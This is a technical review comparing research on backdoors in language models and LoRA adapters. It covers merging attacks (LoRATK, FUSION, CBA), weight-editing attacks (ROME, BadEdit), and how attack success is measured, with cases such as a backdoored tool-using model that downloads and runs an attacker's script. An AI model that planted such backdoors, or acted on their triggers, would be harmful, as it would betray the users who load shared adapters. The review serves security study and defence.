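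This result is about where a backdoor ends up when training can put it anywhere. It doesn't mean that a backdoor needs the feed-forward layers, because adapters restricted to attention matrices also worked before merging. The breakdown by module shows that they became less effective only after the merge.

| Modules in the task adapter | Success, plain merging (%) | Success, feed-forward-only (%) | Clean task score (%) | Task score, feed-forward-only (%) |
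|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, value | 41.83 | 96.16 | 87.55 | 86.97 |
| Query, key | 34.00 | 96.99 | 86.71 | 75.89 |
| Query, key, value | 42.83 | 93.66 | 87.37 | 86.85 |
| All four attention matrices | 96.50 | 97.33 | 88.23 | 87.27 |
| All four and feed-forward | 61.50 | 95.00 | 87.79 | 87.13 |

A likely reason is that separate placement keeps the two adapters from changing the same matrices. If the task adapter changes only query and value matrices and the backdoor adapter changes only feed-forward matrices, no matrix receives two updates. The adapters still affect each other, because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

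Two rows of the table fit this explanation badly. Plain merging worked almost perfectly on task adapters covering all four attention matrices, where every matrix receives two updates, and Liu and colleagues don't explain why. In the last row, feed-forward-only merging reached 95% even though it also puts two updates into the same feed-forward matrices. For those adapters, though, Liu and colleagues gave the backdoor adapter more weight than they did in plain merging, so the difference between the two methods in that row could come from the weight as well as the placement.

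Attack success depends heavily on the strength at which the adapters are merged. In a separate test on Llama, feed-forward-only merging with both adapters at full strength gave 91.43% attack success and a task score of 84.89. At half strength, the task score rose slightly to 86.65, but attack success fell to 66.63%. Doubling the strength of the backdoor adapter alone reduced the task score to 64.80 and attack success to 63.74%, apparently because an oversized update disturbs the model enough to impair the backdoor too.

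Placement also affects how much work the attacker has to do. With plain merging, the attacker needs a separate backdoor adapter for each set of target modules, but a feed-forward-only adapter can be merged into a task adapter with any set. Liu and colleagues also built a variant of their method to avoid a simple check of an adapter's configuration.

On Qwen, the feed-forward-only method mostly failed. When the task adapter had no feed-forward part, attack success was between 0.17% and 1.51% across medical questions and coding, with either trigger design. Plain merging, the weaker method on Llama, scored between 81% and 99% on Qwen. When the task adapter covered the feed-forward layers, feed-forward-only merging worked again, at 97% or more. Liu and colleagues don't comment on these failures and describe the Qwen results as consistent with their main findings. The merged adapters' task scores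 were nearly the same as the clean ones, as would be expected if the backdoor weights had hardly any effect. The failures could have come from the model, the size of the update or a mistake in the merge, but in any case the results don't support a general rule that feed-forward placement makes a backdoor portable.

### How much of the task performance survives

Liu and colleagues argue that a merged adapter stays useful enough to attract downloads. This is largely true on the commonsense tasks with Llama. The average understates how well merged adapters perform there, because most of the loss comes from adapters on the query and key matrices, a layout that isn't among the four most common in the counts of shared adapters. Without those adapters, the average drops from 87.7 for clean adapters to 87.1 for merged ones. Results are worse on other tasks and with the other main base model.

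| Base model | Task | Clean task score (%) | Task score after feed-forward-only merging (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Commonsense | 87.53 | 84.82 | 95.83 |
| Llama | MedQA | 65.03 | 62.68 | 98.00 |
| Llama | MBPP | 43.7 | 34.87 | 99.60 |
| Mistral | Commonsense | 86.18 | 80.54 | 82.36 |
| Mistral | MedQA | 60.00 | 42.22 | 98.99 |
| Mistral | MBPP | 34.3 | 14.45 | 98.92 |

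The Llama coding adapter lost a fifth of its score, and the Mistral coding adapter lost more than half. A user comparing coding adapters would probably not choose the Mistral one. Coding performance seems fragile whichever way the backdoor is added, since mixed training, which did not lower scores on the commonsense tasks, cut the Llama coding score to 16.88. An MBPP answer counts only if the program passes its tests at the first attempt, so a small disturbance can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Liu and colleagues give no coding scores for the base models without an adapter, so we can't tell whether the merged adapters still improve on them.

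The losses were smaller with the trigger design that uses all three phrases. With that design, the merged models scored 40.72 (Llama) and 19.65 (Mistral) on MBPP, and Mistral scored 53.32 on MedQA. The task questions contain no trigger under either design, so the difference must come from what the backdoor adapter does on ordinary inputs. An adapter trained to respond to a longer, more distinctive trigger may interfere less.

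The averages also hide a failure on Mistral. Attack success was only 37% for commonsense adapters covering attention and feed-forward layers, the most common layout among shared adapters for an earlier version of the same Mistral model. Several other merging methods scored almost exactly 33.3% on these adapters, which would be the average if the jailbreak always succeeded and the other two backdoors never did. A model that readily answers harmful requests would get the same score with no working backdoor.

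Plain merging's average coding score of 2.01 on Mistral is not a fair measure of the method, because Liu and colleagues weighted the backdoor adapter more heavily there than on Llama. When the task adapter covers every module, one of their other methods merges the same kinds of adapter at equal weight. In that case the coding score was 34.47, compared with 4.87 at the heavier weighting and 34.6 for the clean adapter. Attack success was 99% at equal weight and 98% at the heavier weighting. The extra weight seems to have sharply reduced task performance without making the backdoor more effective.

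Role-playing adapters are a large part of what people share, so Liu and colleagues also tested one that imitates a television character. They used the trigger design with all three phrases. After feed-forward-only merging, the adapter's score on a role-playing benchmark fell from 26.79 to 26.16, and the attack succeeded 96.4% of the time. After plain merging, the score was 24.12 and the attack success rate was 80.76%. The test covered only one character on one base model, but it is close to the use that makes a stranger's adapter most attractive.

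### Backdoors in adapters that control tools

Users can see when a backdoor makes a model insult someone. But some language models also operate software on the user's behalf, where a backdoor can cause damage before anyone reads the output. *The Philosopher’s Stone*, by Dong, Xue and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025, studied this case with two attacks. POLISHED is for attackers who have suitable task data. It trains on poisoned examples, using a stronger language model to make them read naturally. FUSION is a merging attack for attackers without such data.

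FUSION assumes that the attacker can download an adapter (or a fully fine-tuned model) that users already want, and has some general instruction-following data unrelated to its speciality. The attacker first trains an "over-poisoned" adapter. On ordinary examples this adapter learns the whole answer, but on triggered examples the training counts only the attacker's target text and ignores the rest of the answer. The result is an adapter with an exaggerated link between trigger and target, which may also produce the target on clean inputs. The attacker then adds the two weight changes:

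Δθ_malicious = Δθ_over-poisoned + Δθ_clean.

Dong and colleagues expect merging with a clean adapter to correct the over-poisoning. They argue that the clean adapter makes the model attend to ordinary words, which dilutes the weak, unwanted link between those words and the target, while the strong link from the trigger survives. This is reasonable, but it depends on the relative strength of the two adapters' changes to the model, and in practice the team limited the over-poisoning by adjusting the length of training by hand.

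In the first case study, a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model ran commands on a computer through LangChain, a framework that connects language models to tools. The backdoored model responded to an ordinary request to install software with a command that downloaded and ran the attacker's script. Dong and colleagues used a harmless script in its place. They tested the model on 100 unrelated commands and 100 rephrasings of the request, since a real user wouldn't type the training version word for word.

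After a merge with Vicuna, a popular chat model derived from LLaMA, the attacker's download command appeared in 99% of the responses to the rephrased requests, and 86% of the responses would have run. The command never appeared for unrelated commands. These results come from the best of three settings. With the other two, only 28% and 23% of responses would have run. Ordinary training on poisoned data reached 64% at best. A test that looks only for the attacker's words in the output would have overstated how often this attack does harm, which matters when reading other papers.

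In the second tool-use case study, the model handled email, and the backdoor was meant to make it send a phishing message to a chosen person. Ordinary poisoned training produced the attacker's text in up to 63% of responses, but the merging attack, FUSION, was not effective, although it had succeeded in the first case. Dong and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions surrounding each email request weakened the link between trigger and target. FUSION did better in their misinformation experiments, where it raised the probability of the attacker's keywords on a 13-billion-parameter model from about 50% to nearly 100%.

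Liu and colleagues object that FUSION's training data were less independent of the task than Dong and colleagues claim. Dong and colleagues trained the over-poisoned adapter on a general instruction-following dataset, then merged it with models such as Guanaco and Vicuna, which are also tuned to follow instructions, so both halves of the merge had learned similar things. Liu and colleagues add that the tests of usefulness relied on general benchmarks, which could miss a specialised adapter's loss of its speciality.

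The objection identifies a real limit of the evidence, but the method doesn't require the two datasets to be similar. Liu and colleagues tested FUSION on unrelated tasks. On Llama, the backdoor usually survived, but task performance suffered. The commonsense score was 80.88 with 89.53% attack success, the coding score was 27.41 with 99.56%, and the role-playing score fell from 26.79 to 6.10.

However, this was probably not quite the same attack. Liu and colleagues describe their version of FUSION as merging a backdoor adapter that covers every module into any task adapter. When the Llama task adapter also covers every module, FUSION and plain merging give identical results to two decimal places on every task, so both methods must have used the same backdoor adapter. The comparison therefore tests the effect of which modules the backdoor covers, and can't isolate the effect of over-poisoning,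 the distinctive part of Dong and colleagues' proposal.

Even so, FUSION sometimes came out ahead, and Liu and colleagues say openly that their own methods do worse on some combinations of task, model and backdoor. On Mistral, FUSION kept a coding score of 29.08 and a MedQA score of 56.77, where feed-forward-only merging kept 14.45 and 42.22. They conclude that their approach may be sensitive to the family of the base model, and they also warn against extending the findings to untested backdoor objectives. To look further they compared FUSION with their configuration-matching variant on Qwen. The two were level on MedQA at about 71.5, but the variant was far ahead on coding, at 53.09 against 38.14. (Both summary tables name MBPP in their captions. The detailed results show that the first one is for MedQA.)

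### Training the backdoor for one particular adapter

Merging takes little work because the backdoor adapter is trained independently of the adapter it will join. Chen and colleagues' method, CBA, takes more work because it trains a heavily poisoned adapter on artificial inputs for each target before merging it with the clean original. The clean adapter generates the answers to those inputs and stays attached to the base model during training, so that the poisoned adapter learns to work alongside it. CBA then merges the two adapters with unequal weights.

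The weights depend on how much each part of the clean adapter contributes to its task. Chen and colleagues rescale each of its row-and-column pairs in turn, measure how far the model's output moves on task inputs, and rank the pairs by that influence. The merged weights for pair i are

W_clean(i) · (a − b·rank_i) + W_poisoned(i) · (1 − a + b·rank_i),

where a sets the overall balance and b sets how quickly it shifts down the ranking. Take four pairs numbered from 0 for the most influential to 3 for the least, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.1. The most influential pair keeps 70% of its clean weights and takes 30% from the poisoned adapter. For the least influential pair the shares are 40% and 60%. The backdoor thus goes mainly where the task will miss the original weights least.

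Chen and colleagues tested CBA on four public adapters and compared it with simple merging, which they adapted from FUSION. Each adapter has its own scale for task performance, from 0 to 1.

| Adapter's job | Clean task performance | Simple merging: task performance | Simple merging: success (%) | CBA: task performance | CBA: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether text is safe | 0.931 | 0.885 | 54.7 | 0.954 | 82.4 |
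| General chatbot | 0.830 | 0.810 | 64.0 | 0.816 | 78.2 |
| Masking personal details | 0.957 | 0.961 | 30.8 | 0.963 | 76.6 |
| Answering medical questions | 0.649 | 0.628 | 21.1 | 0.643 | 67.1 |

CBA had a higher attack success rate on all four, between 67% and 82%, compared with 21% to 64% for simple merging. Task performance stayed within about 0.015 of the clean adapter's or rose slightly. On two other adapters, one that writes Russian satirical news and one that turns questions into database queries, CBA's attack success rate was about 94%.

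Tests by Chen and colleagues indicate that CBA's backdoors survive merging mainly because the poisoned adapter was trained for that particular target, rather than because of the unequal weights. When they merged the same poisoned adapters by plain weighted averaging, with no ranking of pairs, attack success at the highest of three weights was 83.1%, 79.7%, 77.0% and 67.6%, in the order of the table. This was slightly above CBA in every case, though the ranking did lower the false trigger rate. When they kept the ranking but replaced the poisoned adapter with one trained in a more ordinary way, attack success on the safety judge fell from 82.4% to 46% or 27%, depending on the replacement. An attacker who wants this reliability therefore needs a separate training run for each target.

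### Why simple merging looks strong in one study and weak in another

Chen and colleagues call simple merging ineffective, while Liu and colleagues report around 96% attack success for a merging method that is only slightly more complicated. Much of this conflict disappears when the same kind of merge is compared. Three of the four public adapters Chen and colleagues tested change only the query and value matrices, and simple merging averaged 36% attack success on those. Liu and colleagues measured 42% for simple merging on Llama adapters with the same layout. The fourth public adapter, the chatbot, also changes the other attention matrices and the feed-forward layers. Simple merging reached 64% on it, close to the 61.5% that Liu and colleagues measured on Llama adapters with that layout.

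The agreement may be partly luck, because the studies differ in almost everything else. The 42% includes a jailbreak score of 100%, without which it would be about 13%. But the high figure in *LoRATK* comes from feed-forward-only merging, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. It would also have broken their requirement that the tampered adapter have the same structure as the original, because it adds feed-forward changes to a query-and-value adapter.

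Other differences could move the results in either direction. Liu and colleagues trained their own task adapters, so they controlled the rank and scaling of both halves of the merge. Chen and colleagues used adapters published by others, which came with different ranks, different α/r factors and base models stored at reduced precision. Their "additive parameter fusion" might mean the exact sum or the sum of the factors. Summing the factors would introduce cross terms, which Liu and colleagues avoided by stacking.

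The triggers also differ. Liu and colleagues used fixed phrases, whereas two of the four backdoors in the CBA experiments respond to a topic, which can be worded in many ways and is presumably harder to recognise after a merge. Topic triggers can't be the whole explanation, though, because simple merging scored 64% on the chatbot, which has a topic trigger, but 31% on the masking adapter, which has a fixed sentence as its trigger.

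The studies also disagree about the effect of further fine-tuning, which ruined most of the Llama adapters in *LoRATK* but lowered task performance by less than 0.02 in the CBA experiments. The backdoor's objective probably explains the difference. An insult or a refusal replaces the answer, so a backdoor that leaks onto ordinary inputs drives the task score towards zero. A slanted opinion or a recommended medicine can appear in an otherwise good answer with little effect on the score.

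One experiment using existing methods could settle most of this. It would take one set of public adapters, including the four that Chen and colleagues used, and use the same backdoor objectives and triggers in every merge. It would then separately vary whether the backdoor adapter covers the same modules as the target or only the feed-forward layers, whether the merge is an exact sum or a sum of factors, and whether the backdoor adapter was trained in general or for that target. The relative strength of the two updates would have to stay fixed, since the Mistral results suggest that changing the weighting alone can ruin an adapter. Each condition would need several training runs and a score for the clean adapter on the same triggered inputs. If feed-forward-only merging still reached 90% or more on query-and-value adapters that strangers had published, one backdoor adapter would work for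 many targets. If it fell to the level of simple merging, or failed on some base models as it did on Qwen, an attacker would need to test and adjust each merge separately.

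## Writing a backdoor into weights by calculation

Merging still requires training a backdoor-only adapter first. An attacker could instead calculate a weight change that makes the model respond to a trigger. The calculation comes from research into how language models store facts and relies on a particular view of their feed-forward layers.

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

In a simple transformer, a feed-forward layer has two matrices with a non-linear step f between them:

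FF(x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) describes the feed-forward layer as a memory. Each row of W₁ acts as a key, a pattern that the layer compares with the input x. The better the match, the larger the corresponding number in f(W₁x). That number multiplies the key's paired value, a column of W₂, and the layer outputs the sum of these products.

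They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 keys in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. Keys in lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as a particular last word, while keys in upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, the word a value favoured most matched the word that followed its key's strongest-activating passage up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower layers, the two words almost never matched.

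A feed-forward layer combines the outputs of many memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases no single memory favoured the layer's top prediction. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value view, but calls it one interpretation of the layer. An edit works with the whole matrix W₂, so it can use the key-value view without finding a single, separate memory.

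### The rank-one edit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "key" differently. Its key is the whole list k = f(W₁x) that reaches W₂, and its value is the list that W₂ produces from that key. The method changes a fact by changing what W₂ produces for one key.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. The researchers gave it a thousand factual statements, such as one placing the Space Needle in Seattle. They disrupted the subject's name with random noise, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer. At the last piece of the subject's name, restoring a feed-forward output in the middle layers raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, while restoring an attention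 output there raised it by only 1.6 points.

They then wrote new facts into a single middle layer with a method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. If W stands for that layer's second matrix, the edit is

ΔW = (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is the key for the subject, such as the Space Needle.
- v is the output that W should produce for k, so that the model goes on to give the new answer.
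- Wk is what the matrix produces for k now, so v − Wk is the correction.
- C is the sum of xxᵀ over the keys x that occur in a sample of ordinary text. It records which directions ordinary keys use and how heavily, and C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- kᵀC⁻¹k is a single number. Dividing by it makes the correction come out at exactly full strength for k.

For any key x, the edit adds s(v − Wk) to the output, where s = (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (kᵀC⁻¹k). The correction v − Wk is the same for every key, and only its scale s varies, with s = 1 for k itself. Of all the changes that make W send k to v, this one changes the outputs for the sampled keys least, measured by squared error. In a backdoor, k would represent the trigger and v would lead the model to the attacker's output.

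### Where false triggers come from

In a two-dimensional example where W and C are both the identity matrix, k = (0, 1) and v = (3, 1), the correction v − Wk is (3, 0), and ΔW has rows (0, 3) and (0, 0). The edited matrix W + ΔW sends (0, 1) to (3, 1) as intended and leaves (1, 0) unchanged. But the input (0.8, 0.6), which partly overlaps with the key, has s = 0.6, so it receives 60% of the correction and becomes (2.6, 0.6). If 60% is enough to change the model's next word, the backdoor fires without its trigger.

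The matrix C can protect such an input if the attacker's sample contains it. Suppose the sample consists of the keys (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). Then C has rows (0.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 1.36), and the formula now gives ΔW with rows (−2.25, 3) and (0, 0).

| Input | Before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with C from the two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the trigger | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
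| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1.25, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (2.6, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

The partly overlapping input is now safe, but the output for (1, 0), which was not in the sample, changes instead. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which gives it far more room to keep keys apart, but the protection still covers only the kinds of text that went into C. An adapter for legal Russian or database queries might use keys that a sample of English Wikipedia barely contains.

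Meng and colleagues measured this kind of leakage for facts. They wrote 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and tested whether each edit affected related subjects for which the old answer was still right. For example, an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris should leave other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. The unedited model gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one for 78.1% of these subjects, and the edited model did so for 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts reduced the figure to 40.4%. The edits also carried over to 96.4% of rephrased statements.

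### What the formula still needs

Finding the formula's inputs, k, v and C, requires data and some optimisation. To estimate C, Meng and colleagues ran a sample of Wikipedia text through the model and recorded the keys. They found k by placing the subject after various short random texts and averaging the resulting keys, because the same name produces a slightly different key in each context.

An optimiser found v by searching for the list of numbers that, inserted as the layer's output, made the model most likely to give the new answer while keeping its general description of the subject much as before. This search uses gradient steps, so only the last stage, from k, v and C to ΔW, is a direct calculation. An attacker still needs the model, some text and a specific target output.

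### From a weight change to an adapter

ROME's ΔW already has the form of a LoRA update. If B is the column v − Wk and A is the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), then ΔW = BA with rank 1. In the first toy case, B = (3, 0)ᵀ and A = (0, 1). *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) also writes ROME's update as one column times one row. Adding the edit to a task adapter would raise the adapter's rank for that matrix by at most one.

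A larger weight difference, such as that between a backdoored full model and its clean original, usually has a much higher rank. The singular value decomposition, which LoRA-X uses to move adapters between models, can approximate it. Written out term by term, the decomposition gives

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where each uᵢ and vᵢ has length 1 and the strengths σ₁, σ₂, … run from largest to smallest. Keeping the first r terms gives a rank-r adapter, and no other matrix of rank r comes closer to ΔW in total squared error. The error is the sum of the squared strengths of the dropped terms.

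A small squared error doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives. Suppose ΔW has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), where the 4 belongs to the task and the 1 to the backdoor. A rank-1 approximation keeps only the 4, so it preserves 16/17 of the squared size, about 94%, but loses the backdoor completely. If the difference contains little besides the backdoor, the strongest terms are more likely to carry it. The approximation also treats all input directions alike, although inputs from real text lie much more along some than others. Any changes in the full model outside the adapter's target modules are lost, whatever the rank.

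### BadEdit

Li and colleagues describe *BadEdit* (2024) as the first work to treat planting a backdoor in a language model as a knowledge edit. They had to adapt the editing method because a trigger can appear in almost any sentence and its internal representation changes with the words around it, so a single key is not enough.

They start with 15 ordinary examples of the target task, which an attacker could collect from public data or generate with another model. They make a copy of each, insert the trigger and change the answer to the attacker's. Each copy supplies one key, from the position of the trigger, and one value, found by optimisation as in ROME. If the columns of K_b are these keys and the columns of R_b are the corrections they need, the backdoor part of the edit is

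R_b K_bᵀ (C + K_b K_bᵀ)⁻¹.

This formula balances the new outputs against the old ones, whereas ROME forces the new output exactly. In the toy case with C as the identity, it would send (0, 1) to (1.5, 1), halfway to the target. BadEdit adds a second term of the same form for the untouched examples, to preserve normal performance on the task. It also spreads the correction over neighbouring layers and processes the examples in small batches, because they interfere with one another when used all at once.

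The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J on four tasks. The backdoors made the models label reviews as negative, label news as sport, name the same wrong mother tongue for everyone, or express dislike of whatever the user asked about. Without worked examples in the prompt, the attacks succeeded 96.4–100% of the time across all four tasks and both models. On the same inputs, the clean models almost never gave the attacker's answer in the first three tasks and gave it 5–7% of the time in the fourth.

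For the review backdoor on GPT-2 XL, Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with fine-tuning all the model's weights. The third column gives the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test, where the clean model scored 44.5.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Unrelated test score | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the 15 examples and their copies | 73.65 | 33.4 | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on 67,349 examples | 99.29 | 31.6 | 7,780 |
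| BadEdit with 15 examples | 100 | 44.3 | 120 |

The count of 15 excludes the data used to compute C, which Li and colleagues took from statistics that others had already computed from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Those statistics can be reused for the same base model, but a new model needs new ones. Full fine-tuning is also a weak comparison for adapters. In the *LoRATK* experiments, training an adapter on mixed clean and poisoned data barely reduced performance on the commonsense tasks, so editing may have less of an advantage for adapters.

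Ordinary performance on the target tasks hardly changed. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-2 XL's accuracy on reviews went from 86.12% to 86.08%. Without them, the clean model scored only 57.8% on a two-way choice, so it had little accuracy to lose. Li and colleagues don't report a false trigger rate under that name. The nearest equivalent is the share of answers to trigger-free questions whose sentiment changed after the edit in the opinion task, which was 0.63% on GPT-2 XL and 1.88% on GPT-J.

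Results were similar on somewhat newer models, with attack success between 91.59% and 100% on Falcon-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The paper's text reports more than 95% for every model and task, but its table lists 91.59% for the smaller Llama 2 on the mother-tongue task. The larger models tended to need more examples to reach high attack success.

BadEdit's backdoors depend partly on exact wording. Rephrasing the prompt lowered attack success by about five points on average. Changing the word for the target label, for example from "negative" to "bad", lowered it by about 20 points, and in the worst case to 58%. The edit apparently ties the trigger partly to a particular word as well as to its meaning.

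Common words also made weaker triggers than rare ones. With the best batch setting, two common words reached between 86% and 92%, while most of the rare words and phrases came close to 100%. With fewer batches, the common words reached 6% at most. Li and colleagues suggest that common words are hard to link to one malicious output because they already have many uses in the model. The geometry of the toy example is consistent with this, since a common word's keys vary a lot and probably overlap with those of ordinary text. The weakness matters for shared adapters because the trigger usually has to be something users write themselves. Li and colleagues say their method may struggle with more complex triggers, such as whole sentences or grammatical patterns, and that they did not explore long-form tasks.

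Li, Liu and colleagues found in their 2026 survey that editing attacks have worked much less well on recent open models. Other work from 2026 computes triggered behaviour in closed form.

### Setting the weights by hand

Hong and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that an attacker can add a backdoor to a network by changing its weights directly, with at least 96% attack success on four image datasets. They note that single neurons can perform the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so an attacker could in principle build any trigger rule from them. The difficulty is doing this in a trained network without damaging what it already does.

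In this method, the attacker silences neurons one at a time to find those the network can do without. The attacker then picks the ones whose activity differs most between ordinary and triggered images, and enlarges the weights leading into them until their activity on the two kinds of image barely overlaps. Next, the attacker strengthens the connections from these neurons to the target class. In image networks, the attacker can also replace a few filters in the early layers with copies of the trigger pattern, which respond strongly wherever that pattern appears.

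On one dataset of small colour photographs, the method reached 100% attack success with 50 sample images, whereas poisoning the training data needed at least 1,000 for a comparable result. The calculation took a few minutes for the standard networks and about an hour for a large face-recognition network. That network's accuracy was 98% before the attack and 99% after.

The method also changes the neurons' biases, constants that a network adds before the non-linear step. Hong and colleagues do this mainly so that later fine-tuning won't undo the backdoor, but a bias also creates a threshold, which ROME's edit lacks. In the toy example, suppose a neuron computes 10 · max(0, x₂ − 0.7), where x₂ is the second coordinate of the input, and adds the result to the first coordinate of the output. The trigger (0, 1) still becomes (3, 1), but the overlapping input (0.8, 0.6) doesn't change, because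 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.7. A standard LoRA adapter changes weight matrices but not biases, so it can't use this part of the method directly.

### Whether editing applies to LoRA adapters

Chen and colleagues conclude that no effective method before theirs could backdoor an adapter without its training data, because adapters don't expose the feed-forward layers. But that reason applies only to adapters without feed-forward modules, and many public adapters have them.

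If an adapter lacks the modules, an attacker could add them, as the feed-forward-only merges in *LoRATK* do. That would break Chen and colleagues' rule that the tampered adapter keep the original's structure, but the rule only defines the attacker they chose to study, and LoRA doesn't require it.

The formula doesn't require a feed-forward layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that ROME can treat any linear transformation as a memory, and applies the edit to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. An edit to an attention matrix may not produce a useful backdoor, however. Meng and colleagues report that editing attention in the late layers of GPT leads to regurgitation, where the model repeats the new answer without applying it more widely. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed output may need less generalisation than a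 fact does, but they didn't test that.

Each key in BadEdit's formula adds at most one to the rank of the change. With 15 triggered examples and up to 15 ordinary ones, the change to each edited matrix has rank at most 30, so a rank-30 adapter could hold it exactly. But many shared adapters have rank 8 or 16, and they already use that space for their own task. Fitting the edit into one of them without changing its rank would mean compressing the combined update and losing part of it.

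Li and colleagues edited full models, and their experiments didn't cover the conditions a task adapter creates. The adapter's changes to earlier layers alter the keys that reach the edited matrix, so an edit calculated for the base model alone may miss its target. The backdoor-only adapters in *LoRATK* also worked almost perfectly on their own, but many failed after a merge. Users may also load the base model at reduced precision, as with the public adapters in Chen and colleagues' experiments, which shifts both the keys and the outputs slightly. The case for edit-based backdoors in adapters therefore rests on algebra, which shows that an adapter can hold such an edit, and on results from full models. Measuring the attack success rate, false trigger rate and task performance of such an adapter would require an experiment.

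## How attack success is measured and what the figures leave out

An evaluator's choices can raise or lower the attack success rate even when the attack stays the same. These choices are the base model, the adapter, the trigger, the method of scoring outputs, the benchmark for the advertised task, and the clean adapter used for comparison.

### The base model and the adapter

Some models already do what a backdoor is meant to make them do. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark from which *LoRATK* took its backdoor objectives, tested unmodified models alongside backdoored ones. The unmodified Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 83% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, although it had not been trained to respond to the trigger. With a jailbreak backdoor, it answered 89%, averaged over five trigger designs. The unmodified 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model answered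 16%, and its backdoored versions averaged 90%. The two backdoored models have nearly the same attack success rate, but the backdoor added about 6 points for Mistral and 74 for Llama 2.

Subtracting a backdoored model's trigger-free rate from its triggered rate can overstate how much the backdoor increases harmful answers. Without a trigger, the backdoored Mistral models answered 58% of harmful requests, compared with 84% for the unmodified model, because their training also included refusals of trigger-free requests. Most of the 31-point gap between triggered and trigger-free inputs therefore comes from extra refusals. Baseline rates from unmodified models can also be imprecise. All four jailbreak rates for the two unmodified Llama 2 models are multiples of 1/19, so they may come from as few as 19 prompts, in which case one answer changes the rate by about five percentage points.

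Without such a baseline, Liu and colleagues' jailbreak results on Mistral are weak evidence of a working backdoor. However, they used a later version of the model, and the 83% figure may not apply to it.

The success of closed-form edits also depends on the model and the prompt layout. The *BadEdit* paper reported at least 91.59% attack success on Llama 2. When Li and colleagues reran the attack for their benchmark on the 7-billion-weight chat version, the review backdoor succeeded 89% of the time without worked examples in the prompt and 65% with them. On Llama 3, it succeeded 61% and 71% of the time. The edit may have had little effect on Llama 3, since unmodified models in the benchmark's other sentiment test gave the attacker's label for 51–57% of triggered reviews. A clean model choosing between two labels would also give the attacker's label about half the time without the trigger,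 so a rate near 50% doesn't show that an edit is easy to notice, although the benchmark paper suggests it does for GPT-2.

### The trigger

Changing the trigger can turn a failed attack into a successful one, even when the model and target behaviour stay the same. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 to give negative answers whenever a trigger appeared. The attack worked on 13% of triggered inputs when the trigger was a phrase containing a number, and on 85% when it was a made-up word. Inserting three triggers at once raised success to 91%.

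The triggers that work best in tests may be ones an adapter's users would never type. Chen and colleagues checked how natural their triggers looked by showing 34 students sets of five inputs, one of which contained a trigger, and asking which seemed out of place. The students picked out the masking adapter's trigger sentence 97% of the time, but they identified the two topic triggers less often than the 20% expected from guessing.

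That study measures whether a reader would notice a trigger in a text. How often a user's own requests would contain the trigger matters more to someone running a downloaded adapter. A made-up trigger word with 96% attack success could therefore do less harm than a common topic used as a trigger with 67%.

### Scoring the outputs

Evaluators can measure attack success by searching outputs for particular strings, using a classifier's label or asking another language model to judge. Liu and colleagues used string matching for all three of their backdoors. They counted an insult or refusal attack as successful if the output matched a target string, and a jailbreak as successful if the output didn't match a refusal. A nonsensical reply to a harmful request would therefore count as a successful jailbreak. The refusal measure also counts refusals that the model would have given without the backdoor.

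String matching can also understate how often a backdoor works. One defence in *BackdoorLLM* raises the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At a temperature of 3.0, the measured success rate of refusal backdoors fell from 84% to 18%. But text generated at that temperature is probably close to gibberish, so a match would fail whether or not the backdoor was active. The benchmark's measure of text quality was identical to two decimal places before and after the change, so it almost certainly wasn't computed from the generated text.

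Chen and colleagues measured attack success differently depending on the adapter. They counted wrong labels for the safety judge, used a language model to classify the chatbot's answers as slanted or not, and searched the medical and masking adapters' outputs for keywords or exposed personal details. A language model can detect a slanted opinion in any wording, but the success rate then depends on its threshold for calling an answer slanted. The clean masking adapter misses about 4% of personal details on its own benchmark, yet its false trigger rate in the backdoor test is zero, so either that test doesn't count some exposed details or its texts were easier.

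### False triggers in the CBA experiments

Chen and colleagues report false trigger rates for both clean and tampered adapters in the experiments on CBA, the method that trains a poisoned adapter for one particular target.

| Adapter | CBA: success (%) | CBA: false triggers (%) | Clean adapter: false triggers (%) | Simple merging: false triggers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety judge | 82.4 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 19.6 |
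| Chatbot | 78.2 | 34.5 | 0 | 38.6 |
| Masking | 76.6 | 18.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Medical questions | 67.1 | 33.8 | 0 | 8.9 |

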